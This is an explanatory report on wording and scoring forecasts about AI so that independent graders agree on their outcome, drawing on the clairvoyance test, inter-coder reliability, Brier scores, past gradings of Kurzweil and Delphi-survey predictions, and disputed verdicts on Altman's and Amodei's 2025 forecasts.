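# How to word and score AI forecasts so that independent graders agree on whether they came true

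## What makes a forecast gradeable?

Grading a forecast means deciding, once its date has passed, whether it came true. For an election result or an oil price, the grader (a person or an artificial intelligence (AI) model) can look up the official count or published price. Many forecasts about AI concern things with no agreed measure, such as when machines will match human workers or how much a new system harms the public. Two careful graders can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. Social scientists who classify newspaper articles or interview transcripts have long had the same problem, and many of their methods also apply to forecasts.

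In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a loosely worded forecast of this kind about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He wrote in *Reflections* that the first agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies" (Altman, 2025).

A year later, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport judged that the forecast had failed. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he granted that agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become very good at programming, but found nothing comparable for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, an OpenAI agent spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. Palazzolo and Muppidi's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* took a similar view.

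The software developer Simon Willison judged the same year using a different definition of "agent". Willison (2025) agreed in the year-end review *2025* that no all-purpose assistant had arrived. But if "agent" means a language model that does useful work by calling software tools over several steps, Willison wrote, then "agents are here", above all for coding and search. By December, Claude Code alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Willison was grading his own forecast that agents would not happen in 2025, and called it half right. A grader who applied the same definition to Altman's sentence could reasonably mark it true. Altman had in effect marked it true by June, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the year had already brought agents capable of "real cognitive work."

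Newport and Willison largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether success in programming is enough for Altman's forecast to count as true. His wording does not settle this, because it gives no threshold for "materially" and no number of companies. Read literally, "may" also makes the claim impossible to refute, because an event that did not happen may still have been possible. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. They also describe two defences forecasters use when events go against them, which are that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. The date in Altman's sentence rules out the second defence, but nothing in the sentence rules out the first.

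Gradeability is different from accuracy and calibration. A forecast is gradeable if independent graders agree on its outcome. It is accurate if the event happened as forecast. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

A gradeable forecast can still be wrong. A January 2025 forecast that no AI system would reach a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad would have been clear, but models from OpenAI and Google reached that score in July. Judging a forecaster's calibration takes far more evidence than grading a single forecast. If 100 events each have a 70% chance, usually between 61 and 79 of them will occur, so even 100 forecasts barely separate a forecaster who rightly says 70% from one who should have said 60%. A calibrated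 forecaster may also not be very useful. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock discusses a forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% and whose events happen at exactly those rates. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but shows little discrimination, which is forecasting researchers' term for the ability to distinguish what will happen from what will not.

### The clairvoyance test

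The standard check on whether a question is clear enough to grade comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, imagined a clairvoyant with access to all future newspapers, all readings of physical instruments and any other quantity that someone could determine. An event is clearly defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it occurred. In later teaching Howard added that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgment. For instance, a company considering a product launch cannot sensibly put a probability on "strong demand", because the clairvoyant would know every future sale but would still have to ask how many sales count as strong.

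Altman's forecast fails the test because the clairvoyant, who knows the output of every company in 2025 and what every agent did there, would still need to ask what "materially" means. Altman could instead have written that at least ten companies in the S&P 500 would state, in filings with the US securities regulator during 2025, that what they call AI agents had cut their annual costs by 1% or more. The clairvoyant could grade that forecast by counting the companies whose filings include that statement.

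Tetlock brought the test into forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to the possible answers to hundreds of questions and organisers score them against what happens. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the best-known tournament in 2011, and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it. In Tetlock's account, a question passes the test when it leaves no room for debate about who was on the right side of 50%. Such questions tend to be about small things. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, but organisers can't score that question as worded.

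A question can pass the test without defining its difficult word. Drazen Prelec of MIT suggested asking forecasters whether a panel of experts would judge, at the end of 2016, that Russia had become more aggressive than in 2015. The clairvoyant can answer because the panel's view is a fact. But the panel members must still decide what "aggressive" means, and they may disagree for the same reasons that Newport and Willison do.

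The larger gap in the test is that real graders, unlike a clairvoyant, must rely on search engines and incomplete records, and have limited time. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. The researchers had AI agents draft 14,073 forecasting questions and put them through automated checks. To pass, a question needed the top mark for lack of ambiguity and a rating of "very certainly yes" on whether an AI agent could later settle it. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained.

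An experienced forecaster then picked 100 of the questions at random, graded them by hand, and concluded that three should be annulled, meaning withdrawn from scoring because nobody could grade them fairly. All three lacked the data needed for grading. A US government shutdown had halted the collection of one set of figures, and the permitted sources did not publish the required data for the other two. Someone who knew the underlying quantities could have answered all three. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, the historical annulment rate is about 8%.

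Time also limits grading. Careful grading took an average of 13 minutes a question, even with AI assistance. Grading the full set would take one person about 325 hours, and adding a second, independent grader would double the total hours. In practice, then, a forecast is gradeable only if graders can reach the same verdict from the written resolution criteria (the conditions under which the forecast counts as true or false), using sources they can access and in the time they have.

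### Agreement, reliability and validity

Content analysis is the systematic coding of texts. A researcher who wants to know whether newspapers have grown more hostile to immigration defines a few categories and writes a codebook, which contains the rules for assigning articles to those categories. Two or more coders then independently apply the codebook to the same articles. The researcher counts and compares the results only if the coders largely agree. If one coder marks 60 of 100 articles as hostile and the other marks 35, any trend in the results could come from changes in the newspapers or from differences between the coders.

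A list of which AI forecasts came true depends on graders' judgments. If one grader finds that a pundit was right 70% of the time and another, using the same forecasts and news archive, finds 45%, neither figure can yet be taken as the pundit's accuracy. Content analysts use the term inter-coder reliability for the degree to which graders working alone from the same rules reach the same verdicts. They measure it with statistics that range from a simple percentage of matching verdicts to indices that account for agreement by chance.

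Validity is distinct from reliability and means that the graded statement captures what the forecast was meant to be about. Tetlock gives the yield on Spanish government bonds as an example of a question that is reliable but weak on validity. Any two graders will read the same number off the same table, but the yield is weak evidence about whether the eurozone will survive. The ten-company version of Altman's forecast has a similar weakness. Graders would agree on what the filings contain, but companies may have claimed savings they never made or omitted real ones.

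Conversely, a forecast can address the right question but be worded too vaguely for graders to agree. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) includes an example from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, which forecast for 2006 that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would likely end with Tehran "backing down". Writers of documents like Stratfor's told Lehner and colleagues that such phrases express something stricter wording would lose, in this case that a government accepts less than it said it wanted. But after a negotiated settlement, one grader could rule that Iran had backed down, another that its opponents had, and a third that everyone could claim success.

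Graders need to agree, but agreement does not guarantee that their verdicts are right, because they can share a mistake. Bosse and colleagues graded their 1,499 questions with three copies of one AI model, two with identical instructions and one with different instructions. The two with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third on 100 or slightly more. Some of the pair's extra agreement presumably came from the shared instructions, and that part is not further evidence that their verdicts were right.

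In this report, "reliability" means agreement between graders, and the "resolution" in "resolution criteria" means settling a question. Both words have different meanings in forecast verification, the branch of statistics that grew up around weather forecasting, where "reliability" means calibration and "resolution" means something close to discrimination.

### The Brier score

Once graders have a verdict, they can score a probability against it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

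(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happened, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it did not.

Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every question. The original version of the score adds the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every figure on a yes-or-no question, so scores from different sources are not always comparable. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* identifies the original version as the one the IARPA tournament used.

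The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so shading the number up to look bold or down to look safe makes the expected score worse.

The formula treats the recorded outcome as correct, so a disputed outcome can affect the score more than a difference in skill does. On a 70% forecast, reversing the verdict changes the score by 0.40. Four such reversals in a set of 100, all in the same direction, shift the average by 0.016. Bosse and colleagues report a gap of about that size between forecasts by two leading AI models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149). Part of any grading error cancels out of that comparison because both models answered the same questions under the same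 verdicts, but it wouldn't cancel this way between two pundits who forecast different events.

### Grading old prose and writing questions in advance

Grading is much easier when the question is written before anyone answers it than when the grader has to start from something already published. One question in the IARPA tournament was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The question writer specified the event, place, threshold and deadline, and the forecasters gave a probability. Graders could still have disagreed about whether a drowning after two boats collide is a "violent incident", but about little else.

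With old prose, the grader has to reconstruct all of this. Lehner and colleagues worked out a procedure and tried it on fourteen documents about international politics, including two US National Intelligence Estimates. They extracted 237 forecast events, keeping close to the original wording even where it was vague. Several readers then inferred from each document how likely its writers seemed to think each event was, setting aside their own opinions. A different group, the raters, worked separately to research what had happened. They never saw the documents, so they did not know whether an event had been forecast to happen or not to happen. They could answer true, false, leaning one way, or "I don't know".

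The readers did reasonably well, though some consistently read more confidence into the same text than others. The two furthest apart averaged 0.71 and 0.62. Where two raters both gave a firm true or false, they agreed 79% of the time. A majority rule produced 115 true events and 72 false ones, leaving 50 of the 237, about a fifth, with no usable verdict. One of the intelligence estimates implied that outside actors would not be "a major driver of violence" in Iraq. One rater ruled this false and the other did not know. Under the procedure, the single ruling stood, so the forecast, with an inferred probability of 0.83, was scored with an error of 0.83. On whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq, one rater answered yes and the other no, so the event was excluded.

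The forecasts discriminated poorly between events that happened, which had an average inferred probability of 0.74, and events that did not, which averaged 0.52. Calibration was better, with an average error of 0.11. These results cover only the 187 events that yielded a verdict. The fifth of events without a verdict is unlikely to be a random sample, since vague events are the most likely to leave raters split or unsure.

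Grading old prose takes extra work, but it can show how published forecasts fared, which tournaments cannot. Lehner and colleagues observe that Tetlock's earlier research on political experts tested them on carefully constructed questions and did not examine the forecasts they had actually published. Most public claims about AI are more like Altman's sentence than a tournament question, so they have to be graded as written.

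Hindsight can bias how people interpret a vague forecast. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event failed to occur and as a high one if it did. Graders who write resolution criteria late face the same temptation. Someone who sets the threshold for "materially" in 2026 already knows roughly what agents did in 2025, and can pick a threshold that makes Altman right or wrong. Hiding the forecast from raters removes some of that freedom, because a rater who does not know what the forecaster expected cannot lean towards or against it. But such a rater would be hard to find for a sentence as widely quoted as Altman's.

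## How far did graders of old technology predictions agree?

One published assessment of technology predictions by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, found 7% correct, and another found 86% correct. The graders may have interpreted the same predictions differently, graded different predictions, or converted similar verdicts into percentages differently. To separate these causes, several people have to grade the same list of predictions independently. Few reviews of old technology predictions have done this, and some of the largest recorded only one verdict per prediction.

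### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, published *The Year 2000*. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts from industry and universities independently grade the whole list.

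*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the five-point scale the experts used. The marks were 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 ("Okay") for a good one that had come true, 3 for "Not Yet", 4 ("Oops") for one that was just wrong, and 5 for "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the eight marks for each forecast and called it accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that threshold. Albright found about 80% of forecasts correct in computers and communication, and 50% or less in every other field.

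The experts differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had occurred, and they agreed much more on some items than on others. "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" was among the items with the most consensus, and "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills" was among those with the least. The first item leaves little to interpret, because companies either sell satellite television to households or they don't. For the second, a lenient grader could accept any new exercise class, while a strict one could require something that changed how people train. Muehlhauser also attributes the difference to wording.

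Some of the spread comes from the scale, which combines what happened with how impressive the prediction was. Two experts who agree that nobody has made humans hibernate can still give that forecast a 3 and a 5. The averaging rule is also strict. If seven experts answer "Okay" and one answers "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, even though seven of the eight think it came true. A forecast can pass only if at least half the panel thinks it came true, so counting every forecast that at least half the panel accepted would have given a success rate of 45% or more. Muehlhauser, who did not have the individual marks, guessed that averaging made little difference to the overall results.

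Readers can also disagree about how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers that Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90–95% of the list to come true, or may have given 90–95% of the items a high probability, perhaps between 65% and 90%. He prefers the first reading, but they were overconfident on either one.

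### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted what life would be like in 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided this description into 172 statements for volunteers from two online forums to grade. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and graded as many as they liked, from 10 to all 172. Together they gave 531 verdicts, about three per statement, choosing from "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" and "false".

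Armstrong gave the graders seven instructions. They were to judge the United States as it was up to 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years. A prediction had to be something that a person in 1999 could have profited from believing. Graders were not to mark a prediction down for being trivial, and they were to judge each statement on its own, using the neighbouring statements only for context. The last instruction was to follow the random order.

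The other two clauses covered vague wording. Under the first, graders decided for themselves what words such as "many", "most" and "routinely" meant by asking how a reader in 1999 would have understood them. Under the second, graders were to give no "benefit of the doubt", so they could not accept an ambiguous statement merely because hindsight made one reading look obvious. All graders therefore had the same policy on doubtful cases, but each chose their own thresholds. Two graders could follow the instructions perfectly, set different thresholds for "routinely", and reach opposite verdicts.

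Of the 531 verdicts, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and about 12% were "cannot decide". Graders chose a plain "true" or "false" 59% of the time, rather than a weak verdict or "cannot decide". One person graded all 172 statements and contributed almost a third of the verdicts, but giving each of the nine graders equal weight barely changed the result.

A second group of volunteers graded the predictions through Youtopia, a website where people earned points for good works. They were harsher than the first group, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Both groups graded the same list, except for one statement that Youtopia left out by accident, so a difference in the predictions cannot explain the gap of 12 percentage points.

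Youtopia's volunteers followed a different procedure. They chose which statements to grade, and their instructions omitted the clauses about judging only the statement at hand and following a random order. They gave 171 first verdicts and only 33 second opinions, which they entered in a separate column, presumably with the first verdict in view. At least 138 statements therefore had a single grader, and one strict volunteer who graded many of them could have lowered the overall score. Omitting the clause about judging only the statement at hand may also have lowered it, if volunteers marked a statement down because the one before it was false. The gap shows that a new set of volunteers can change a forecaster's score considerably, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the people and how much from the procedure.

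### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the same book's predictions for 2019 and far more graders. Thirty-four people graded some or all of the 105 statements, and 24 graded every one. Together they returned 3,078 verdicts, or about 29 per statement. Armstrong recruited them in April 2020, when the pandemic had closed schools and offices in many countries, and told them to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019. The date mattered because, as one reader pointed out, Kurzweil's predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely went from false to true within months.

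About 24% of the verdicts were "true" or "weakly true" and 65% were "false" or "weakly false". To measure disagreement, Armstrong numbered the verdicts from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false" and calculated the standard deviation for each statement. The standard deviation is 0 when everyone gives the same verdict and 2 when half say "true" and half say "false". The average across the 105 statements was 0.97.

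As an illustration, suppose that six of ten graders answer "false", two "weakly false", one "cannot decide" and one "weakly true". The standard deviation is then about 1.0, so on a typical statement most graders leaned the same way and a minority did not. Dealing out all 3,078 verdicts at random would have given a standard deviation of about 1.5. The graders did clearly better than that, but how much they agreed depended heavily on the statement:

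| Kurzweil's statement about 2019 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| "The all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing" | 0 |
| Computers are "largely invisible" and embedded in walls, furniture, clothing and bodies | 0.84 |
| Electronic devices have "fully replaced" rotating memories, such as hard disks | 1.6 |
| Computing is everywhere, so a student's not having a computer "is rarely an issue" | 1.7 |

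The graders were unanimous on five statements, all of which they judged false. All five concerned virtual reality or similar technology, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images. Even the statement rated closest to true, that a human underclass would still be an issue, averaged 1.3, so some graders gave it less than the top rating.

Unanimity on these items is weak evidence that their wording was clear. "Fully convincing" is vague, and graders would probably have disagreed about it if virtual touch had been fairly good in 2019. The technology was nowhere near that point, so the answer was the same on every reasonable reading. Wording matters more when a prediction is close to true, because graders then have to decide exactly what each word means.

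Armstrong suggested that graders of the statement about students may have differed over how far "everywhere" extends or what counts as rarely being an issue. A grader thinking of well-off school districts could answer "true", while one thinking of families who share a single phone could answer "false".

Vague wording explains the split over hard disks less well. "Fully" leaves little room for exceptions, and data centres still used huge numbers of hard disks in 2019. Armstrong thought the prediction was false. Graders who accepted it may have got the facts wrong by thinking of their own laptops, or they may have read "fully" as "mostly", and the standard deviation of the grades doesn't show which.

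Graders gave the most "cannot decide" verdicts to the statement that scientists now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions. Readers objected that anatomists had known this long before 1999. The graders probably struggled to decide whether a statement that was already true when Kurzweil wrote it counts as a prediction, and none of the five verdicts was meant for that case.

### How much of the gap in Kurzweil's scores is disagreement?

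Kurzweil rated his own predictions far more favourably than the volunteers did. Armstrong cites two of his assessments, which counted 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) and 127 of 147 (86%). The 127 included 12 predictions that had missed their date by a year or two, but Armstrong's graders also allowed two extra years, so lenient treatment of dates does not explain the difference from the volunteers' 42%.

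Some of the gap between Kurzweil's figure and the volunteers' arises because Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the predictions at different points. As a rough calculation, suppose Armstrong had simply cut Kurzweil's 147 predictions into 172 smaller ones. Each prediction that Kurzweil called correct should then contain at least one true statement, so at least 127 of the 172, or 74%, would be true. The real lists don't match up this neatly, but 74% is much closer to Kurzweil's figure than to the volunteers', which suggests that most of the gap comes from graders judging the predictions differently.

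The 7% score comes from a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022 and graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions taken from Wikipedia. The list spans several decades, with target dates from 1985 onwards. The engineer considered 59 of the predictions clear enough to judge and graded 4 of them true. Counting three borderline cases as true would have raised the score to 7 of 62, or 11%.

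The gap between 7% and 86% is weak evidence of how two people would grade the same claim, because the software engineer used a different list of predictions and a different rule for compound ones. One prediction was that people in 2009 would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. The engineer marked it false because only the book-sized computers existed. A volunteer using Armstrong's scale could have agreed about which of these devices existed and still marked the prediction "weakly true".

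A forecaster's score can depend as much on how the verdicts are combined as on the verdicts themselves. The 3,078 verdicts on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 support at least three different scores. Counting every "true" and "weakly true" gives 24%, while counting only "true" gives 12%. Averaging the verdicts on each statement and counting the statements whose average rounds to "true" gives 3 out of 105, or about 3%. Anyone comparing two published scores needs to know how each was calculated.

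### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) covers predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Leech's firm, Arb Research, searched 475 files of the writers' non-fiction, about a third of what they had published, and had contractors help grade the hundreds of predictions it found. Graders could mark a prediction as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or in a middle category for ambiguous cases and near misses. If the middle category is excluded, Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Counting near misses as misses would lower all three figures.

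Arb published one verdict per prediction, so its results don't show how often graders agreed. But it published the full list and offered critics $5 for each entry they persuaded it to change. One reader challenged several of the Heinlein verdicts.

In a 1949 essay, Heinlein forecast that space travel would arrive well within fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because it took him to mean travel for ordinary people. The reader thought any space travel should count, since Heinlein was writing eight years before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Arb's data collector then quoted the preceding passage, in which a couple discuss a frail aunt who has moved to the Moon. The reader found a copy of the essay and accepted that the context pointed considerably towards mass travel. Much of the disagreement arose because the reader had first judged the forecast with less of the text than Arb had.

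More context did not settle a disagreement over a second Heinlein prediction, that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door" and would be yours when you paid for it. Arb read this as a forecast of cheap commercial trips and marked it wrong. The reader thought it meant that the technology would be ready whenever someone was willing to fund it, and considered that correct. Both knew that nobody had travelled to another planet, but neither changed their interpretation.

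The third case was Heinlein's forecast that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked it as right. After the reader objected, the data collector agreed that this was an error and moved the forecast to the middle category, though the reader would have called it a plain miss. The data collector also said that most of the entries fell far short of the clairvoyance test.

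Paying critics is a cheap way to find mistakes, but it cannot replace a second, independent grader. Critics challenge the verdicts they happen to notice, and an independent grader might have reversed many of the rest.

### Larger reviews with a single verdict

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes a more controlled way of grading. The consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts looking ten or more years ahead from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*. Its analysts used a standard list of definitions for vague words and fixed rules for awkward cases. For example, if a document gave a single target year, they allowed the event to happen early or late by up to 30% of the forecast's time span, or six years either way for a 20-year forecast.

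Under the rules, small differences in wording could change whether a forecast counted as realised. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as realised because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then does not.

One analyst researched each forecast and recorded how much interpretation it had needed, on a scale from 1 ("all interpretation") to 5 ("no interpretation"). A senior analyst then checked the work. This should catch careless errors, but because the senior analyst was reviewing an existing verdict, it does not show how often two people starting from scratch would have agreed. Lehner and colleagues' raters did start from scratch, so their study of political forecasts could report an agreement rate. Bryce settled 435 of the 761 forecasts it considered assessable (57%) and left the rest unsettled for lack of time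 or good evidence.

The largest case comes from Japan, where the government has surveyed experts roughly every five years since 1971 about when particular advances will arrive over the next thirty years. In these Delphi surveys, experts answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers in between. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that twelve panels of experts later sorted the 4,320 topics from the first five surveys into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized", and put about 70% in the first two categories.

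A panel could grade a topic "partially realized" either because only some parts of it had happened or because it had been realized only on some interpretations. According to Yokoo's Japanese original (2010), each panel reached its verdict through joint discussion. Members who disagreed about what a topic meant could therefore settle on this middle category, and the published result would not show that they had disagreed.

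The middle category is large. The Institute for Future Engineering (2011), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, gives the verdicts that panels reached about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Year of grading | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
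| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey was 10% right or 68% right, depending on whether partly realised topics count as right. The decline in the first column may reflect a change in topics rather than worse forecasting by the experts. Topics about the widespread use of a technology rose from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth. The institute notes that these topics are hard to grade, because adoption depends on social conditions, and that panels often called them partly realised. Panels may also have become stricter. To check that, a later panel would have to regrade an earlier panel's topics without seeing the old verdicts.

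Experts in the fifth survey expected in 1992 that AI imitating the brain's thought process would be developed in 2017. At the end of 2009, the panel judged that this had been partly realised. Yokoo lists it among 13 topics that arrived more than five years early. All 13 were only partly realised, so a stricter panel could have judged that none had arrived.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) divided the earlier "partly realised" category into subcategories, including one for topics with an unclear definition that had been realised to some extent. Researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles on 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. They sent the topics they could not settle objectively to a network of experts, and specialists with experience of the surveys made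 the final decisions. About 70% of topics were again graded as realised or partly realised, but this does not show that the two sets of graders agreed, because most of the topics were new and the earlier panels had marked the 147 from the fifth survey as not realised.

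## Why do people reach different verdicts on the same AI forecast?

Armstrong published his volunteers' verdicts on Kurzweil's forecasts without their reasons, so he could only guess why they disagreed about the one on hard disks. The graders' reasons are better documented for a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code. Over the following year, journalists, a research group and Amodei himself graded the forecast, and most of them explained how they had reached their verdicts.

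### The 90% forecast

On 10 March 2025, Amodei answered a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He said "we are finding" that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" is not far off, and he thought "we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still decide what an application should do and whether its design was secure.

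The forecast has a percentage and a time limit, so it is more precise than most public claims about AI. But Amodei did not say whose code he meant, which code counts, or how much help from a model makes code AI-written. It is also unclear whether to grade the forecast after three months or six. Journalists soon supplied some of these details themselves. Three days later, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) changed "the code" to "all the code produced", and one of its photo captions dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast.

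The verdicts of September 2025 were unfavourable. Two reporters at The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude about the forecast, and it gave the forecast an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code, but only 20–25% of the code that reaches production, meaning the software people use. The news site Futurism gave the verdict "Not even close" in *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said*. ITPro was milder in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, writing that the forecast "hasn't quite come to fruition" and that AI's share of code across whole industries would be extremely hard to measure.

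Amodei disagreed. In September he said the share at Anthropic was "70, 80, 90%". In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

Both remarks appear in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote in October 2025. Redwood concluded that the forecast had not come true. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that engineers merged into code that colleagues might use or the company might deploy. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. Redwood thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included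 scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

Verdicts in 2026 were more favorable. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from early that year, Amodei said of the forecast, "That happened, at least at some places". He also called it "a very weak criterion", because AI can write 90% of the lines and still be far from replacing engineers. He added that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved the forecast for its first anniversary, expecting to laugh at it. Its *Claim Chowder* (2026), published on 13 March, concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right", but that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the lines of code written that day.

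| Grader and date | Whose code | Which code | Time since the forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, September 2025 | Everyone's | All code, with a separate figure for production code | Just under 6 months | Failed |
| Amodei, October 2025 | Anthropic's and some other companies' | Not stated | 7 months | "Absolutely true" |
| Redwood Research, October 2025 | Anthropic's | Merged lines | 7 months | Not true |
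| Amodei, early 2026 | "Some places" | Lines | About 11 months | Happened |
| Daring Fireball, March 2026 | Everyone's | All lines, including those of software that nobody would otherwise have written | 12 months | Not exactly right, but 90% may now be true |

### How the choices change the verdict

Verdicts depend most on whose code the grader counts. Some readers took "what we are finding" as a sign that Amodei was describing his own company. One commenter in an online discussion argued that if he had used the same phrase about a world where AI writes 90% of grant applications, nobody would have concluded that Anthropic was writing grant applications. Redwood called the Anthropic reading the charitable one and said a grader could also reasonably apply the forecast to all professional software engineering, where it did much worse.

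Figures from outside Anthropic support Redwood on this. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the US Python functions it examined on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. TechSpot reports that the AI-written share of code at Google was 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. If even Google was only at about half in late 2025, the forecast almost certainly failed for the industry as a whole, and the remaining dispute is only about Anthropic and companies like it.

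At Anthropic, the verdict depends on which code a grader includes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A footnote explains that Anthropic's leaders had been quoting 90% or more because their estimates also covered scripts and experimental code. News outlets chose different figures from the same document. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder used "over 90%".

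Counting lines raises another problem because AI can add code without replacing any that people write. Suppose a company's programmers write 100 lines a day, and AI starts adding 900 lines of small tools that nobody would otherwise have built. AI now writes 90% of the code, though the programmers write as much as before. Daring Fireball thought something like this had happened across the industry. Redwood decided to count such extra code as long as it was the sort of thing Anthropic's employees might have written. Another grader, in an online discussion, marked the forecast false because they rejected lines as a measure altogether.

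None of the graders in the table said how much a person can edit AI-written code before it stops being AI-written. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* gives a figure of 70–90% for code written "with Claude Code assistance", which could include a function that an engineer planned and largely rewrote. One start-up founder told The Information that 90% of front-end code, which runs the visible parts of websites and apps, might be AI-written "or initially drafted in some way by AI". Some code also has no obvious author. When Anthropic counts merged lines, it classes code generated by other software as not written by Claude, although no person typed it either. If Claude wrote 80% of the lines and such software produced 5%, leaving the 5% out of the total would raise Claude's share to 84%.

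The grading date matters because the share was rising so quickly. The Information wrote that more than six months had passed, but its column discusses a court ruling on Google from 2 September 2025, so it came out about a week before the six months were up. A week made no difference for the industry as a whole, where the forecast was far off, but a few months could change the verdict for Anthropic. In the 2026 interview, Amodei said he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", but it had been closer to eleven. Counting six months from the date he remembered would move the deadline to late 2025.

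Redwood took "three to six months" to mean that Amodei's best guess was about four and a half months and that he gave the forecast roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six. On that reading, missing the deadline is a moderately bad result for Amodei but does not refute him outright. Redwood expected a reasonable version of the forecast to take 9 to 15 months. After 14 months, Claude had written just over 80% of merged lines by Anthropic's count. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code contributions by September 2026, about a year after the deadline.

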